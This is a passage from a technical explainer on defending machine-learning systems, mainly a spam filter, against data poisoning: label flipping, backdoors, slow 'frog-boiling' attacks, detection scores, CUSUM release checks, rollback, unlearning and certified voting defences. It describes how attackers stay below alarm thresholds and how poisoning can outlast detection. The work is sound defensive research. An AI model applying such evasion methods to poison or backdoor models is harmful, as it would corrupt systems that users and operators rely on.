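| 500 | 94.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| 250 | 89.0% | 88.0% | 0.1% |
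| 125 | 62.7% | 83.4% | 0.0% |

With 125 poisoned images, the older method made the backdoor stronger because it removed clean images and left the poisoned ones. SPECTRE worked in every case, but Hayase and colleagues chose how many images to remove based on the true number of poisoned images, which an operator wouldn't know.

### Testing what an example does

The most direct check measures how an example changes the model. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, the 2008 paper that introduced the dictionary attack, Nelson and colleagues call this "reject on negative impact". For each new message, they drew 20 training messages and 50 test messages from the existing mail. They trained the filter with and without the new message and counted how many more mistakes it made with the message included. They repeated this five times and averaged the results.

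In a small trial, this check caught every dictionary-attack message and wrongly flagged none of 120 ordinary spam messages. Each attack message made the filter misjudge an average of at least 6.8 more legitimate messages, while the average for each ordinary spam message was at most 4.4, so a cut-off between these figures separated the two.

The check could not distinguish the contractor's spam against rival bids from ordinary spam. That attack affects future mail, so the damage may not show on a sample of past mail.

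Flipped labels are also hard to detect with this test, because one flip has almost no effect by itself. A single dictionary-attack message contains tens of thousands of words and can distort a small training set, but the spammer's 201 flips only work together. Testing single examples also takes a lot of computation. Müller and colleagues point out that the operator has to retrain for each one. The mail provider would need 500,000 small training runs a week, plus the runs for comparison.

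The provider would do better to test labels in groups, such as all the labels from one source or one account. It retrains without the group and checks whether results improve on the slices of the trusted set that an attacker might target. If the spammer has a majority of 201 labels to 199, leaving out any account that supplied 20 of his labels restores the correct result. If he has 300 to 100, leaving out one such account doesn't change the result, and the provider has to leave out several suspicious accounts together.

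### The October 2026 audit

Dey and Islam compared most of these scores on FLIP, the label-only backdoor. For each of four pairs of classes, such as "dog to cat", the attack flipped 1,500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 labels.

They measured detection by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen flipped label scores higher than a randomly chosen correct one. Random scores give 0.5 and perfect ones give 1. For the pair "dog to cat", they ran the same neighbour test on different features:

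| Source of the features | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Model trained on the flipped labels | 0.546 |
| DINOv2, a public image network that never saw the labels | 0.967 |
| Model trained on the correct labels | 0.995 |

The model trained on flipped labels learned to place the mislabelled dogs among the cats, so their wrong labels now matched those of their neighbours. An operator couldn't use the model trained on correct labels, because an operator who had those labels wouldn't need to check them. But its result shows that the problem comes from fitting the wrong labels, not from this kind of model.

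The mail provider should therefore avoid using features from last week's filter, which may have learned from earlier flips. It could instead use a language model that someone else trained without the provider's labels. This advice applies only to scores that compare a label with the features. A clustering method that looks for hidden groups did much worse on the DINOv2 features, because DINOv2 had not learned anything about the attack that would separate the groups.

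Dey and Islam then removed the suspicious images and retrained. The table gives results averaged over three runs, with trimmed class averages computed on DINOv2 features.

| Pair and defence | Images removed | Accuracy on clean images | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck to deer, none | 0 | 89.5% | 99.7% |
| Truck to deer, SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.9% | 1.0% |
| Truck to deer, class averages | 2,981 | 92.2% | 0.2% |
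| Dog to cat, none | 0 | 89.3% | 94.7% |
| Dog to cat, SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.1% | 51.3% |
| Dog to cat, class averages | 2,728 | 91.9% | 24.3% |

SPECTRE removed 20% of every class, while the class-average test removed about 6% of the data and gave better results on both pairs. The comparison seems fair to SPECTRE on "truck to deer", because its results there are close to those the FLIP paper reported for it. On "dog to cat", SPECTRE would do much better if the operator knew which class the attacker was targeting, but operators rarely know this.

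The class-average test was also faster. Including the final retraining, it took about 1.08 times as long as one ordinary training run. SPECTRE took twice as long as one run because it first requires a model trained on the suspect data.

#### Why good detection scores can mislead

For a further comparison, every score had to remove the same number of images. These are the results for "dog to cat", with 2,728 images removed:

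| Score, on DINOv2 features | AUROC | Attack success after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 0.967 | 53.6% |
| Nearest neighbours, weighing how similar they are | 0.971 | 56.9% |
| Class averages | 0.951 | 23.0% |
| Trimmed class averages | 0.951 | 25.7% |
| Confident Learning | 0.959 | 67.3% |

Confident Learning had a higher AUROC than either class-average test but left more than twice as much of the attack in place. The smaller differences could be due to chance, since the trimmed version's result had a standard deviation of 2.5 points across runs.

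AUROC is misleading here because it measures the whole ranking, while the operator acts only on the top. Suppose 2,728 of the 48,500 correct labels scored above every flip, and all the flips scored above the remaining correct labels. The AUROC would be 0.944, but removing the top 2,728 images would remove no flips. An operator should choose between tests by retraining on a copy of the data with known flips and measuring the resulting models.

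#### Harder pairs and realistic cut-offs

On three of the four pairs, attack success was still between 24% and 25% after the class-average test. For "dog to cat", about six percentage points of that are ordinary errors unrelated to the attack. In all three pairs, some images of the first class look so much like the second that a flipped label on them seems plausible. "Truck to deer" had no such images by Dey and Islam's measure, and the test removed that attack completely. This fits the explanation that the test misses flipped labels on lookalike images, but they tested only one pair without such images.

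The study also shows that choosing a cut-off is hard. With a cut-off of 0.5, the neighbour test caught 91% of the flips for "truck to deer" and 68% for "dog to cat", and wrongly flagged about 3.5% of correct labels in each case. At the "dog to cat" rates, if the test were run on the mail provider's labels with 1% flipped, only 16% of the labels it flagged would be flipped ones.

The same cut-off did not work for the untrimmed class-average score, which has a different scale, and caught only 4% of the "truck to deer" flips. The study used the neighbour test to decide how many images the trimmed version should remove, so the trimmed version's good results don't show that an operator could have found the right cut-off without that test. A set of trusted images can help an operator choose a cut-off. With 1,000 trusted images, the neighbour test caught 82% of the "dog to cat" flips when the cut-off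 was set to flag 5% of the trusted images, and 39% when it was set to flag 2%.

#### How far the results apply

The study covers one dataset, one type of neural network, one attack with one working trigger, and one poisoning budget. DINOv2 also suits CIFAR-10 unusually well. Without further training, its features are enough to classify 96% of the images correctly by their neighbours.

Mail may be harder because phishing messages imitate real ones. A language model might place a fake bank message next to the bank's real mail, and the neighbour test would flag its "spam" label, even though that label is correct. Features that describe the sender and the links would help, but the provider would have to test this on its own mail.

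An attacker who knows which test the operator uses can weaken it. When Dey and Islam gave the attacker this knowledge, the test that had worked best against an attacker without it lost the most effectiveness. Switching to a different test didn't reliably help, although removing the flagged images still reduced the attack's effect somewhat. Their attacker was limited in ways that a real one might not be, so these results may overstate how well the defence works.

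### What removal can't repair

Removing half of the flipped labels may stop the attack or leave it working, depending on how many the spammer flipped. If he has flipped 201 of a sender's 400 labels and the provider removes half of those, about 100 false labels remain against 199 correct ones, and the filter blocks the mail. If he has flipped 300, removing half leaves 150 false labels against 100 correct ones, and the filter still delivers it.

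The backdoor experiments had similar results. For "dog to cat", the neighbour test removed 68% of the flips, but the attack still succeeded 54% of the time with the remaining 480 or so. In one run against an attacker who knew the test, one check caught 45% of the flips and another caught 28%, but Dey and Islam couldn't distinguish the resulting models over three runs.

Removing an example also discards the information in it. If the provider removes all 400 messages from the suspicious sender, the filter has to judge that sender by its resemblance to others. Staff could instead relabel all 400 in less than seven hours, which would give the filter 400 correctly labeled examples. When there isn't time for this, the provider could keep the suspicious messages but give them less weight in training. Dey and Islam suggest trying this but tested only removal.

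### Why a check on one batch can miss frog boiling

A frog-boiling attacker adds too few flips in any one round to change the number of flags noticeably. Without an attack, the mail provider's test flags about 5,000 labels a week, with a standard deviation of about 70 due to chance. A sudden attack with 1,000 flips is easy to notice because it adds 850 flags, but the spammer who begins with 20 false reports adds only about 17, which is well within the normal variation.

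If the provider removes every flagged message automatically, it will probably remove most of those 20 and may stop the attack there. If staff review only a sample of the flags, they will probably find few of the 20. The test also gets worse as the attack grows. By the tenth week, 200 of the 250 labels on the spammer's domain are false. A false label then disagrees with about 20% of its neighbours and a correct one with about 80%, so the test flags the correct labels from users who reported the spam.

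Class averages can drift in the same way, which is the weakness of the centroid detector. If the provider calculates them from labels it accepted in earlier rounds, each accepted flip moves the average used to judge the next one. The provider can prevent this by calculating the averages from a trusted set, but staff have to keep adding new mail to the set as honest mail changes.

Some frog-boiling attacks produce no labels that look wrong. In the attack on intrusion detectors by Li and colleagues, each new example lay just on the normal side of the current boundary and entered training as "normal". A label check would probably accept such examples in every round, so the operator also needs tests that add up small changes over many rounds.

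## Detecting slow change across rounds and rolling back

Suppose the provider's mail filter catches 95% of spam, and an attacker lowers this recall by 0.2 percentage points a week. The provider compares each new filter with last week's and has set an alarm for any fall in recall of more than 0.5 points. The attack never triggers the alarm, but after a year recall has fallen by 10.4 points.

### Comparing with an older filter

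The simplest remedy is to compare every new filter with the first one. With the same 0.5-point limit, this comparison triggers the alarm in week 3, when the total fall reaches 0.6 points.

Honest change would eventually set off this alarm too. If recall slips by 0.05 points a week because spammers improve, the total passes 0.5 in week 11. A cumulative sum, often called CUSUM, leaves room for such slippage. Let *d*ₜ be the fall in recall in week *t*, *k* the weekly fall that the operator is willing to ignore, and *h* the threshold for an alarm. The sum starts at zero, and each week

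*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *d*ₜ − *k*)

The alarm sounds when *S* exceeds *h*. With *k* = 0.1 and *h* = 0.8, benign slippage of 0.05 points leaves the sum at zero. The attack adds 0.1 a week and sets off the alarm in week 9.

| Week | Fall since last week (limit 0.5) | Fall since the first filter (limit 0.5) | Cumulative sum (limit 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.6, alarm | 0.3 |
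| 8 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 9 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.9, alarm |

The formula gives the largest fall from any earlier week, minus 0.1 points for each week since. A CUSUM therefore also compares the current filter with an older one, and the last week when the sum was zero is a first estimate of when the trouble began.

An attacker who knows the allowance can lower recall by 0.1 points every week, or 5.2 points a year, without raising the sum. The provider therefore also needs a limit on how far recall can fall in total below that of a fixed filter. This attacker would cross a two-point limit in week 21. Ordinary slippage of 0.05 points a week would cross it in week 41, and staff would have to find out why.

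The Page-Hinkley test is a common drift detector. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2020) describes the test as adding up the differences between current accuracy and average accuracy over a window of older examples. If that window moves forward, a slow attack gradually lowers the average as well, so an operator who uses the test against frog boiling should keep the window fixed.

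### Measuring a fall of 0.2 points

The table treats recall as known exactly, but the provider has to estimate it from a sample of spam in its trusted set. With *n* messages, the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error, is

√(recall × (1 − recall) / *n*)

At 95% recall, an estimate from 2,000 messages has a standard error of about 0.5 points. If the provider draws a new sample every week, the difference between two weeks has a standard error of about 0.7 points. The alarm for a 0.5-point weekly fall would sound in nearly one week in four, even if recall never changed. The CUSUM threshold of 0.8 would also be far too low.

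The provider would need about 47,500 trusted spam messages to reduce the standard error to 0.1 points. Labelling them at one minute each would take staff about 790 hours.

A paired comparison needs far fewer. The provider runs both filters on the same messages and looks only at those on which they disagree. If the older filter catches *b* messages that the new one misses, and the new one catches *c* that the older one misses, then

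fall in recall = (*b* − *c*) / *n*, with a standard error of about √(*b* + *c*) / *n*

Suppose that after three weeks *b* is 21 and *c* is 9. The fall is 12 messages in 2,000, or 0.6 points, and its standard error is about 0.27 instead of 0.7. If the filters were equally good, each of the 30 disagreements would be equally likely to favour either one, and the chance of at least 21 favouring the older filter would be about 2%. This is suspicious, but a provider that tests every week should expect a few such results by chance. By week 9, *b* might be 48 and *c* 12, which would happen by chance less than once in 100,000 tries.

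The method works best when the two filters are similar. Retraining from scratch can change many borderline verdicts at random, which raises *b* + *c* and therefore the standard error. The provider can measure this effect by training two filters on the same data with different random starts and counting their disagreements.

### A release procedure

Before each release, the provider could do the following:

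1. Run the new filter, last week's filter and a fixed older filter on the trusted set, and compare recall and false positives overall and by slice.
2. Update a cumulative sum for each slice.
3. Run the new filter and the fixed one side by side on a day of live mail, while last week's filter still makes the decisions, and sort their disagreements by sender and by kind of message.
4. Check the total movement from the fixed filter against limits set in advance.
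5. Release the new filter if it passes, and store it with its training data. If it fails, keep last week's filter running while staff look for the cause.

The second step needs a sum for each slice because an attack on a small slice can lower overall recall too slowly to exceed the overall allowance. Suppose 40 of the 2,000 trusted spam messages imitate one bank and the filter catches all 40 at first. An attacker then makes it miss two more of them every week. Overall recall falls by 0.1 points a week, which the allowance cancels exactly, so the overall sum stays at zero even once the filter misses all 40. On the slice, recall falls by five points a week, so a sum with an allowance of one point and a threshold of ten raises an alarm in week 3, when the filter misses six of the 40.

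Testing many slices also produces more false alarms. With 50 independent slices and a 1% chance of a false alarm on each, about 39% of weeks would have at least one. Cutting the chance to 0.1% per slice brings this down to about 5%, but real attacks then take longer to detect.

The live comparison in the third step can reveal slices that nobody thought to test, and it needs no labels. If the fixed filter blocks all 250 of a spammer's weekly messages and the new one delivers them, his domain will be near the top of the list of disagreements. Staff then have to judge only a few of those messages.

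The limits in the fourth step should cover each slice as well as the total. For example, the provider might allow recall to fall by two points overall and by ten points on any slice. The provider shouldn't replace the fixed filter automatically. If it did so every eight weeks and allowed a fall of 0.5 points each time, an attacker could lower recall by more than three points a year without breaking the rule. Staff should explain the changes so far before approving each replacement, and keep testing against the older filters.

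### Evidence for fixed references

Newton, a defence for network coordinates, gives the clearest experimental support for a fixed reference. Seibert, Becker and colleagues (2012), in *Securing Virtual Coordinates by Enforcing Physical Laws*, built it on Vivaldi, a coordinate system that treats every pair of computers as if a spring joined them. All the computers start at the origin, and the forces between them should balance, so their average position should stay there. Each computer calculates the average position of itself and some randomly chosen neighbours, and flags a possible attack if that average is more than 20 milliseconds from the origin.

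In a simulation, 10% of the computers carried out a frog-boiling attack. Under an older defence, whose reference point moved with the data, the average position drifted almost to (100, 100). Under Newton, it reached about (13, 15), roughly 20 milliseconds from the origin, before the honest computers identified and ignored the attackers.

Attackers can keep the average at the origin if they move in opposite directions, just as an attack on one slice of mail can leave overall recall almost unchanged. Newton therefore has two more rules. One of them checks whether nearby computers move as the forces on them predict, and its error rates show the usual trade-off:

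| Allowed difference | Malicious updates caught | Honest updates rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 10 ms | 98% | 57% |
| 20 ms | 95% | 27% |
| 35 ms (chosen) | 84% | 11% |
| 50 ms | 61% | 6% |

Fixed thresholds still allow some movement. Seibert and colleagues tested attackers who knew the thresholds and stayed just below them. Even when these attackers controlled 30% of the computers, they barely increased the prediction error, because each threshold limited the total movement. Accuracy began to fall only when 60% or more of the computers were malicious.

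The mail provider can't copy these rules directly because spam doesn't follow laws of motion. The closest equivalent would be a list of messages whose correct treatment will never change, such as mail carrying known malware or the provider's own password-reset notices. The provider shouldn't release a new filter that gets any of these wrong. This check would catch errors only on the kinds of mail in the list.

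Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Model Dynamics for Accumulative Poisoning Discovery*, found that the age of the reference copy matters too. They studied the attack by Pang and colleagues that prepares a model over many batches and does most of its damage in the last one. They run the same training example through the current model and an earlier copy, and measure how much the two outputs differ. The attacker designs examples to affect the current model, so they should affect a much older copy differently.

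The table shows the average difference for two image classifiers on CIFAR-10. The age of the earlier copy is in epochs, or passes through the training data.

| Age of the earlier copy | ResNet, clean | ResNet, poisoned | VGG-11, clean | VGG-11, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 epochs | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| 12 epochs | 0.46 | 1.09 | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| 20 epochs | 0.47 | 1.58 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
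| 28 epochs | 0.73 | 4.02 | 1.98 | 3.65 |
| 36 epochs | 2.46 | 4.10 | 5.70 | 14.54 |

For VGG-11, comparison with a recent copy gave the reverse of the expected result, and only the older copies separated poisoned examples from clean ones. For ResNet, the ratio was best at 28 epochs and fell at 36. The oldest model is not always the best reference, so an operator could keep several, for example from one month, three months and a year ago.

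Zhu and colleagues used the measure to decide which inputs to correct before training. On CIFAR-10, the attack reduced accuracy from 86.3% to 50.4% without a defence and to 77.3% with theirs. Limiting the size of each training step was simpler and gave much of the same protection, leaving accuracy at 75.1%. Their main results report accuracy rather than the share of poisoned examples caught or clean ones wrongly flagged. The attack altered images but not labels, so the results are stronger evidence for using an older reference than for using this test to detect flipped labels.

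An attacker can try to avoid detection by keeping the retrained model close to the older one, but this greatly limited the damage in one test of this attack on an undefended model. The strictest version of the constraint reduced the damage done by the final batch from 30 points to about five.

### Renewing the trusted set

If the provider never updates its trusted set, the spam in it soon becomes outdated. But the provider has to update the set with incoming mail, some of which the attacker writes.

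Even if staff label every message in the trusted sample correctly, an attacker can distort the measured result by sending many messages. Suppose the filter's recall on ordinary spam has fallen from 95% to 93%. The attacker floods the provider with crude spam that the filter always catches, until it makes up 30% of the spam in the trusted sample. Measured recall is then 0.7 × 93% + 0.3 × 100% = 95.1%, which hides the fall. To prevent this, the provider can keep only one copy of near-identical messages, cap the number from each sender, and give each kind of mail a fixed weight in the total.

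Staff should draw new messages at random from all mail, including blocked mail, and label them without seeing the filter's verdict or the users' clicks. If they saw either, their labels might repeat the errors that the set should reveal. Two people could label each message, with a third settling disagreements, so that no dishonest employee could change the set alone.

The provider could replace 100 of the 2,000 spam messages each week, which would renew the set in 20 weeks. After each change it should rerun the fixed filter on the new set. If recall falls from 95% to 94% only because the new messages are harder, both filters will do worse, so the drop won't appear as movement in the paired comparison. The provider should also keep a permanent sample of older messages, since an attacker may want the filter to stop catching a kind of spam that has become rare.

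### Training a detector to recognise slow attacks

An operator might instead train a classifier to recognise frog boiling, as Becker, Seibert and colleagues tried in *Securing Application-Level Topology Estimation Networks* (2011), the year before Newton. Each computer in Vivaldi keeps an estimate of its own error. Their classifier used the median of these estimates, its change over the last one to four time steps, and how quickly that change was speeding up or slowing down.

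Decision trees, which classify examples through a series of simple questions, did very well on frog boiling alone. In simulations with 1,740 computers, they caught 98% to 99% of the attack periods and wrongly flagged 1% to 3% of the normal ones. On 500 real machines, they caught 96% to 98% and wrongly flagged 3% to 5%. Support vector machines did much worse in the simulations, wrongly flagging about two thirds of the normal periods.

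The trees also failed when they had too few normal periods to learn from. In two mixed attack sequences, only 5% to 7.5% of the time was free of attack, and on the real machines the trees wrongly flagged 52% to 95% of the normal periods.

The good results may also be too optimistic. Becker and colleagues tested the trees on randomly chosen moments, so the training data contained other moments from just before and after. In the tests of single attacks, only the first 30% of the time was normal, so a tree could have learned to tell an early period from a late one. This might explain why the trees still caught about 98% of an attack that was a thousand times slower, even though such an attack would hardly change the error over four time steps. A fairer test would train on some runs and test on entirely different ones.

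To train a detector, the mail provider would also need examples of past frog-boiling attacks, which few operators have. The provider could simulate attacks, but a detector trained on them might miss an attacker who behaves differently.

### Telling an attack from drift

These tests show that the filter has changed, but the cause may not be an attack. Korycki and Krawczyk point out that standard drift detectors measure how much new data differs, not whether it is malicious. They distinguish attacks that scatter individual corrupted examples from attacks that add groups of similar examples to imitate a real new pattern.

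One drift detector uses a neural network that learns to reconstruct examples together with their labels, and treats a change in the trend of the network's errors as drift. To resist poisoning, the network limits the influence of extreme examples and ignores inputs that look corrupted. Experiments compared it with five standard detectors on 12 streams of at least a million examples each. The streams were poisoned by flipping between 5% and 25% of the labels at random or by adding between 10 and 100 false groups of 250 examples.

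Their detector came first on all 12 streams against both kinds of attack. The size of its lead is unclear, because they define their score as a loss of accuracy, where lower should be better, but their tables treat higher scores as better. If the tables are right, every detector did worse against the false groups, which made up at most 2.5% of any stream, than against the random flips. They measured the accuracy of the classifier that depends on the detector, so they don't give rates of missed attacks or false alarms. They also assume that real drift keeps growing while attacks tend to come and go, so a patient frog-boiling attack would look like real drift.

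Yudin, Reddy and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor Attacks During Retraining of Machine Learning Models*, tried to distinguish poisoned inputs from honest new ones by replacing some important features of an input with random values and measuring how much the model's output changed. The random values should damage any backdoor trigger in the input and change the output sharply. In one test on network traffic, the output changed by about 225% for poisoned inputs, 150% for honest traffic from an application the model had never been trained on, and 25% to 75% for familiar traffic. The best cut-offs across their models were around 140% to 160%, so this method would probably also flag some honest new traffic.

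Poison detectors can fail badly on drifting data. In the same experiments, an earlier detector called DUBIOUS made errors on 32% of the examples in the traffic data, and on 72% when applied to the unfamiliar application. These methods don't help much with label flipping, because a flipped label leaves no trigger in the input for noise to damage.

The mail provider can learn more by tracing where the change came from. If the new filter delivers mail from a domain that the fixed filter blocks, staff can ask who supplied the labels that caused this, whether independent sources agree with those labels, and who benefits from the change.

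| Evidence | More likely drift | More likely an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Who supplied the influential labels | Many accounts with long, varied histories | A few accounts, or many that opened together |
| Independent sources | Staff and other users agree with the new labels | Staff disagree, or only one source supports the change |
| Who gains | Many unrelated senders | One sender, or several with the same owner |

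The provider can find the influential labels by retraining without one group of accounts at a time and checking whether the change disappears. Staff could check the second row by labeling 50 messages from the domain without seeing the existing labels. Sources that copy each other shouldn't count as independent. The third row is weak evidence at best, because a legitimate newsletter also benefits when its readers move it out of the spam folder.

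Comparing the fixed filter with the new one on current mail also helps. When spam changes for reasons other than an attack, the fixed filter usually becomes worse at catching it than the new one. If the fixed filter catches more of some type of current spam, the new filter may have learned something false about that type, or the training window may have dropped the examples it needed.

This comparison can't detect an attack that stops the filter from learning. Korycki and Krawczyk describe attackers who add contrary examples during a real drift so that the model fails to adapt. Both filters would then miss the new spam, and only measuring their recall on fresh trusted messages would reveal the failure.

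Staff often don't need to prove an attack before they act. If they find that 48 of the 50 messages are spam, the provider should correct those 48 "not spam" labels, whatever the motive. The motive matters more for deciding whether to close accounts and search for other damage. Korycki and Krawczyk warn that attackers can use up an operator's labelling budget with strange examples, even when experts recognise them as malicious, so the provider should limit the time spent on any one source.

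### Responding to an alarm

The provider first stops training on new outside labels but continues to store them. It also preserves the current filter, the training sets and the record of who supplied each label. It can keep filtering mail throughout.

The provider then returns to a filter from before the suspect data, which may be much older than last week's. In the example at the start of this section, the cumulative sum triggers an alarm in week 9 and was last at zero before week 1. If the suspect accounts supplied their first labels three weeks before that, the provider should go back to a filter trained before those labels arrived. A provider that stores only its last four filters would have no clean one. Providers need to keep filters and training data for longer than their slowest test takes to detect an attack.

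The older filter won't recognise the newest spam, so rolling back completely could do more harm than the attack. The provider should compare both filters on current trusted mail before rolling back. If the damage is confined to one slice of mail, the provider can use the older filter for that slice and the current one for the rest.

To trace the source, the provider can adapt a method from Newton. When the average position moves, a computer adds up the forces that each neighbour has applied over time and measures how much of each total points in the direction of the movement. The neighbour with the largest result is the main suspect. The provider can add up each account's labels on the messages whose verdicts have changed, counting +1 for a label that supports the change and −1 for one that opposes it. An account that supplies two supporting labels a week looks ordinary, but after nine weeks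 its total is 18. Some honest accounts will also have high totals, so staff should look for links between accounts before closing them.

The provider can then retrain from scratch without the suspect labels. It also has to replace the default labels that the corrupted filters produced. At 76,000 a week, these come to 684,000 over nine weeks. That is far too many for staff to check, but the older filter can relabel them, and staff can concentrate on recent spam that it doesn't recognize. The retrained filter should go through the same release procedure, with the older filter as its fixed reference. The provider can then reopen its sources one at a time.

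### Whether unlearning can replace retraining

Weekly retraining makes this recovery affordable for a spam filter. Retraining a large language model can cost far more, so researchers have looked for ways to remove the influence of particular examples from a finished model, an approach called machine unlearning.

In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight such methods on image classifiers and language models. They gave each method every poisoned example, which is more than an operator would usually have. The attacks included backdoors, attacks that lowered overall accuracy, and attacks that caused errors on chosen inputs. No method undid all of the attacks, even with a fairly large computing budget, and a method's success depended on the task. Retraining without the poisoned examples removes their influence completely. In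 a January 2026 revision, Pawelczyk and colleagues still conclude that unlearning offers limited benefit over retraining.

They also provide a test that an operator could use on its own system. Before training, the operator adds a faint random pattern to some inputs and keeps a copy of each pattern. Training leaves a slight correlation between these patterns and the model's gradient, here the direction in which a change to the input would raise the loss fastest. The operator then uses the unlearning method to remove those inputs. If the method has worked, the correlation should be no stronger than with new random patterns. The test takes one training run, while some earlier tests require hundreds of extra models. A model that passes may still contain traces of a different attack.

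Retraining works only if the operator has found enough of the poison. Schoepf and Foster (2024) note in *Potion* that the examples left behind can put the backdoor back into the new model. Their unlearning method, which is for operators who have identified only part of the poison, reduced the average accuracy loss caused by unlearning to 1.41%, from 5.68% with an earlier method. *Potion* deals with triggers, and a method that removes a trigger may fail on attacks that have none, so this result doesn't contradict Pawelczyk and colleagues.

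*Delta-Influence* (2024) combines tracing with unlearning. It uses influence functions, which estimate how much each training example contributed to a prediction without retraining the model for every example. It considers two attacks with triggers and one that alters images but leaves their labels correct. None is pure label flipping, so an operator would have to test the method on flipped labels before relying on it.

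An attacker may also target the unlearning process. *Hard to Forget* (2021) describes users who supply specially chosen data and later ask the operator to delete it, which makes some unlearning methods much slower. An operator who plans to use unlearning in an emergency should measure its worst-case running time as well as its accuracy, and keep in reserve the data and computing capacity for a full retraining.

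## Limiting what any few labels can do

Label checks and release tests will miss some false labels, so an operator should also train the model in a way that limits the harm from those labels. Some methods for doing this are supported only by test results, while others come with a certificate, which is a proof that a prediction can't change unless someone alters more than a stated number of training examples.

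### Replacing variance in ANTIDOTE

The backbone-traffic detector described earlier looks for the directions in which traffic varies most, so an attacker can mislead it with a few large bursts of junk. *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) presents a version that is harder to mislead, and *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (Nelson, 2010) explains how it works.

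ANTIDOTE replaces variance with a measure based on medians. It takes the distance of each value from the median, finds the median of those distances, and scales the result to match the standard deviation of normally distributed data:

spread = 1.4826 × median of |*x*ᵢ − median of all *x*|

For the values 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14, the standard deviation is 1.6 and the median-based measure is 1.5. If an attacker changes the 14 to 100, the standard deviation rises to 39.6, while the median-based measure stays at 1.5. The attacker would have to control half of the values to move the median-based measure as far as he likes.

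No formula gives the direction with the largest spread of this kind, so ANTIDOTE tries a grid of angles and then searches more finely around the best one. It also needs a new alarm threshold, because the old one assumed that the traffic left unexplained by the normal patterns follows a Gaussian distribution. With the new patterns, that traffic has more extreme values, so the old formula would have raised too many false alarms. ANTIDOTE sets the threshold from a Laplace distribution, which allows for more extreme values, and fits that distribution using medians.

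In Nelson's tests, the ordinary detector missed 3.7% of simulated floods when there was no poisoning. After an attacker had added an average of 10% to the traffic on his path for a week, the detector missed 28%, compared with 24% in the 2008 tests. ANTIDOTE missed about half as many floods as the ordinary detector at any given level of poisoning.

Nelson measured false alarms across all thresholds with a score like AUROC. On clean data, ANTIDOTE was slightly worse than the ordinary detector, but with 5% extra traffic it was better. With 10% extra, ANTIDOTE was still close to ideal. With 20% extra, the ordinary detector was close to guessing. The false-alarm rates may be too low because Nelson had no verified labels and counted traffic as normal only if it was close to a smoothed forecast, which excluded the most unusual honest traffic.

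The attack that did the most damage to the ordinary detector did the least damage to ANTIDOTE, but Nelson points out that it was designed for the ordinary detector. An attack designed for ANTIDOTE might do more damage. Medians also offer little protection when one party supplies most of the data. The fraudster who sends all the mail used to train his own newsletter detector can move its median as easily as its average.

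### Training against simulated flips

*Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* (Bal et al., 2025) describes FLORAL, a defense that trains a support vector machine against a simulated attacker. The attacker flips the labels of influential training examples, and FLORAL then trains the model to recover. Bal and colleagues describe this as a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other responds. The game is not zero-sum, because the attacker's gain doesn't have to equal the model's loss.

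The simulated attacker can choose examples far from the decision boundary as well as those near it. A false label in either place can shift the boundary, and Xiao and colleagues found in experiments that distant flips often did more harm.

Bal and colleagues compared FLORAL with other robust methods and also tested it with RoBERTa, a language model. As the attacker's budget grew, FLORAL stayed more accurate than baselines trained on the poisoned data. Bal and colleagues also tested FLORAL against attacks it wasn't designed for, including the search by Paudice and colleagues.

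This evidence covers only the attacks they tried, and a different attack might still succeed. The mail provider should run the same label-flipping tests on FLORAL as on its own filter. It should also check how FLORAL handles rare honest mail, because a model trained to expect false labels may learn too little from a few correct labels that differ from all those around them.

### Deriving a certificate from votes

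*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each, and combines their predictions by vote. This gives a guarantee that holds for every possible choice of flips.

Suppose the mail provider splits its 100,000 messages into 920 parts of about 109 messages each and trains a small filter on each part. For a new message, 620 filters vote "spam" and 300 vote "legitimate". Each flipped label is in only one part, so it can change at most one vote. In the worst case, each flip moves a vote from "spam" to "legitimate" and cuts the lead of 320 by two, so 160 flips produce a tie at 460 votes each. If the provider blocks mail when there is a tie, the message is still blocked after 160 flips. Otherwise, the decision withstands only 159.

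In general, if the leading class has *n*₁ votes and the runner-up *n*₂,

flips survived = (*n*₁ − *n*₂ − *t*) / 2, rounded down

where *t* is 0 if a tie leaves the prediction unchanged and 1 if it doesn't.

The provider can calculate this after an attack, using data that already contains false labels, because the proof covers correcting labels as well as falsifying them. If no more than 160 of the labels are false, correcting them all would not change the decision on this message.

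#### Keeping each example in its part

The proof fails if a flip can move an example to another part. Suppose the provider assigned messages to parts using a code calculated from both the text and the label. A flip would then remove the message from one part and add it to another, which could change two votes. Each flip could reduce the lead by four, so the decision would be certain to survive only 80 flips.

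For label flipping, Levine and Feizi sort the examples without using their labels and assign them to the parts in turn, so flipping a label doesn't move any example to a different part. This also makes the parts nearly equal in size. But the method assumes that outsiders can't add inputs. At the mail provider, a spammer could send one extra message that came early in the sorted list, which would move every message after it to the next part and could change all 920 filters.

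The provider should instead choose each message's part by hashing its text alone. The message then stays in the same part regardless of its label or what other people send. Adding a message changes one part, so it uses one unit of the attacker's budget, the same as flipping a label. Rewriting an existing message may use two, since the new text can be assigned to a different part.

Training must also be repeatable. If the same data could produce different filters, a vote might change even if no label was flipped. Levine and Feizi therefore sort the data within each part and fix the random numbers used in training. The filters also mustn't share anything learned from the labels, such as a reputation score for each sender, because one flip could then affect all of them.

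### What the votes cost

Each model is trained on little labelled data, so the vote may be less accurate than one model trained on all of it. To reduce this loss of accuracy, Levine and Feizi first learned features from all the images without their labels and gave the same features to every model. They then measured how many labels could be flipped with at least half of the test images still classified correctly by the vote.

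| Dataset | Models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Flips survived by half | Total training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 89.1% | 90.9% | 25 | 0.8 hours |
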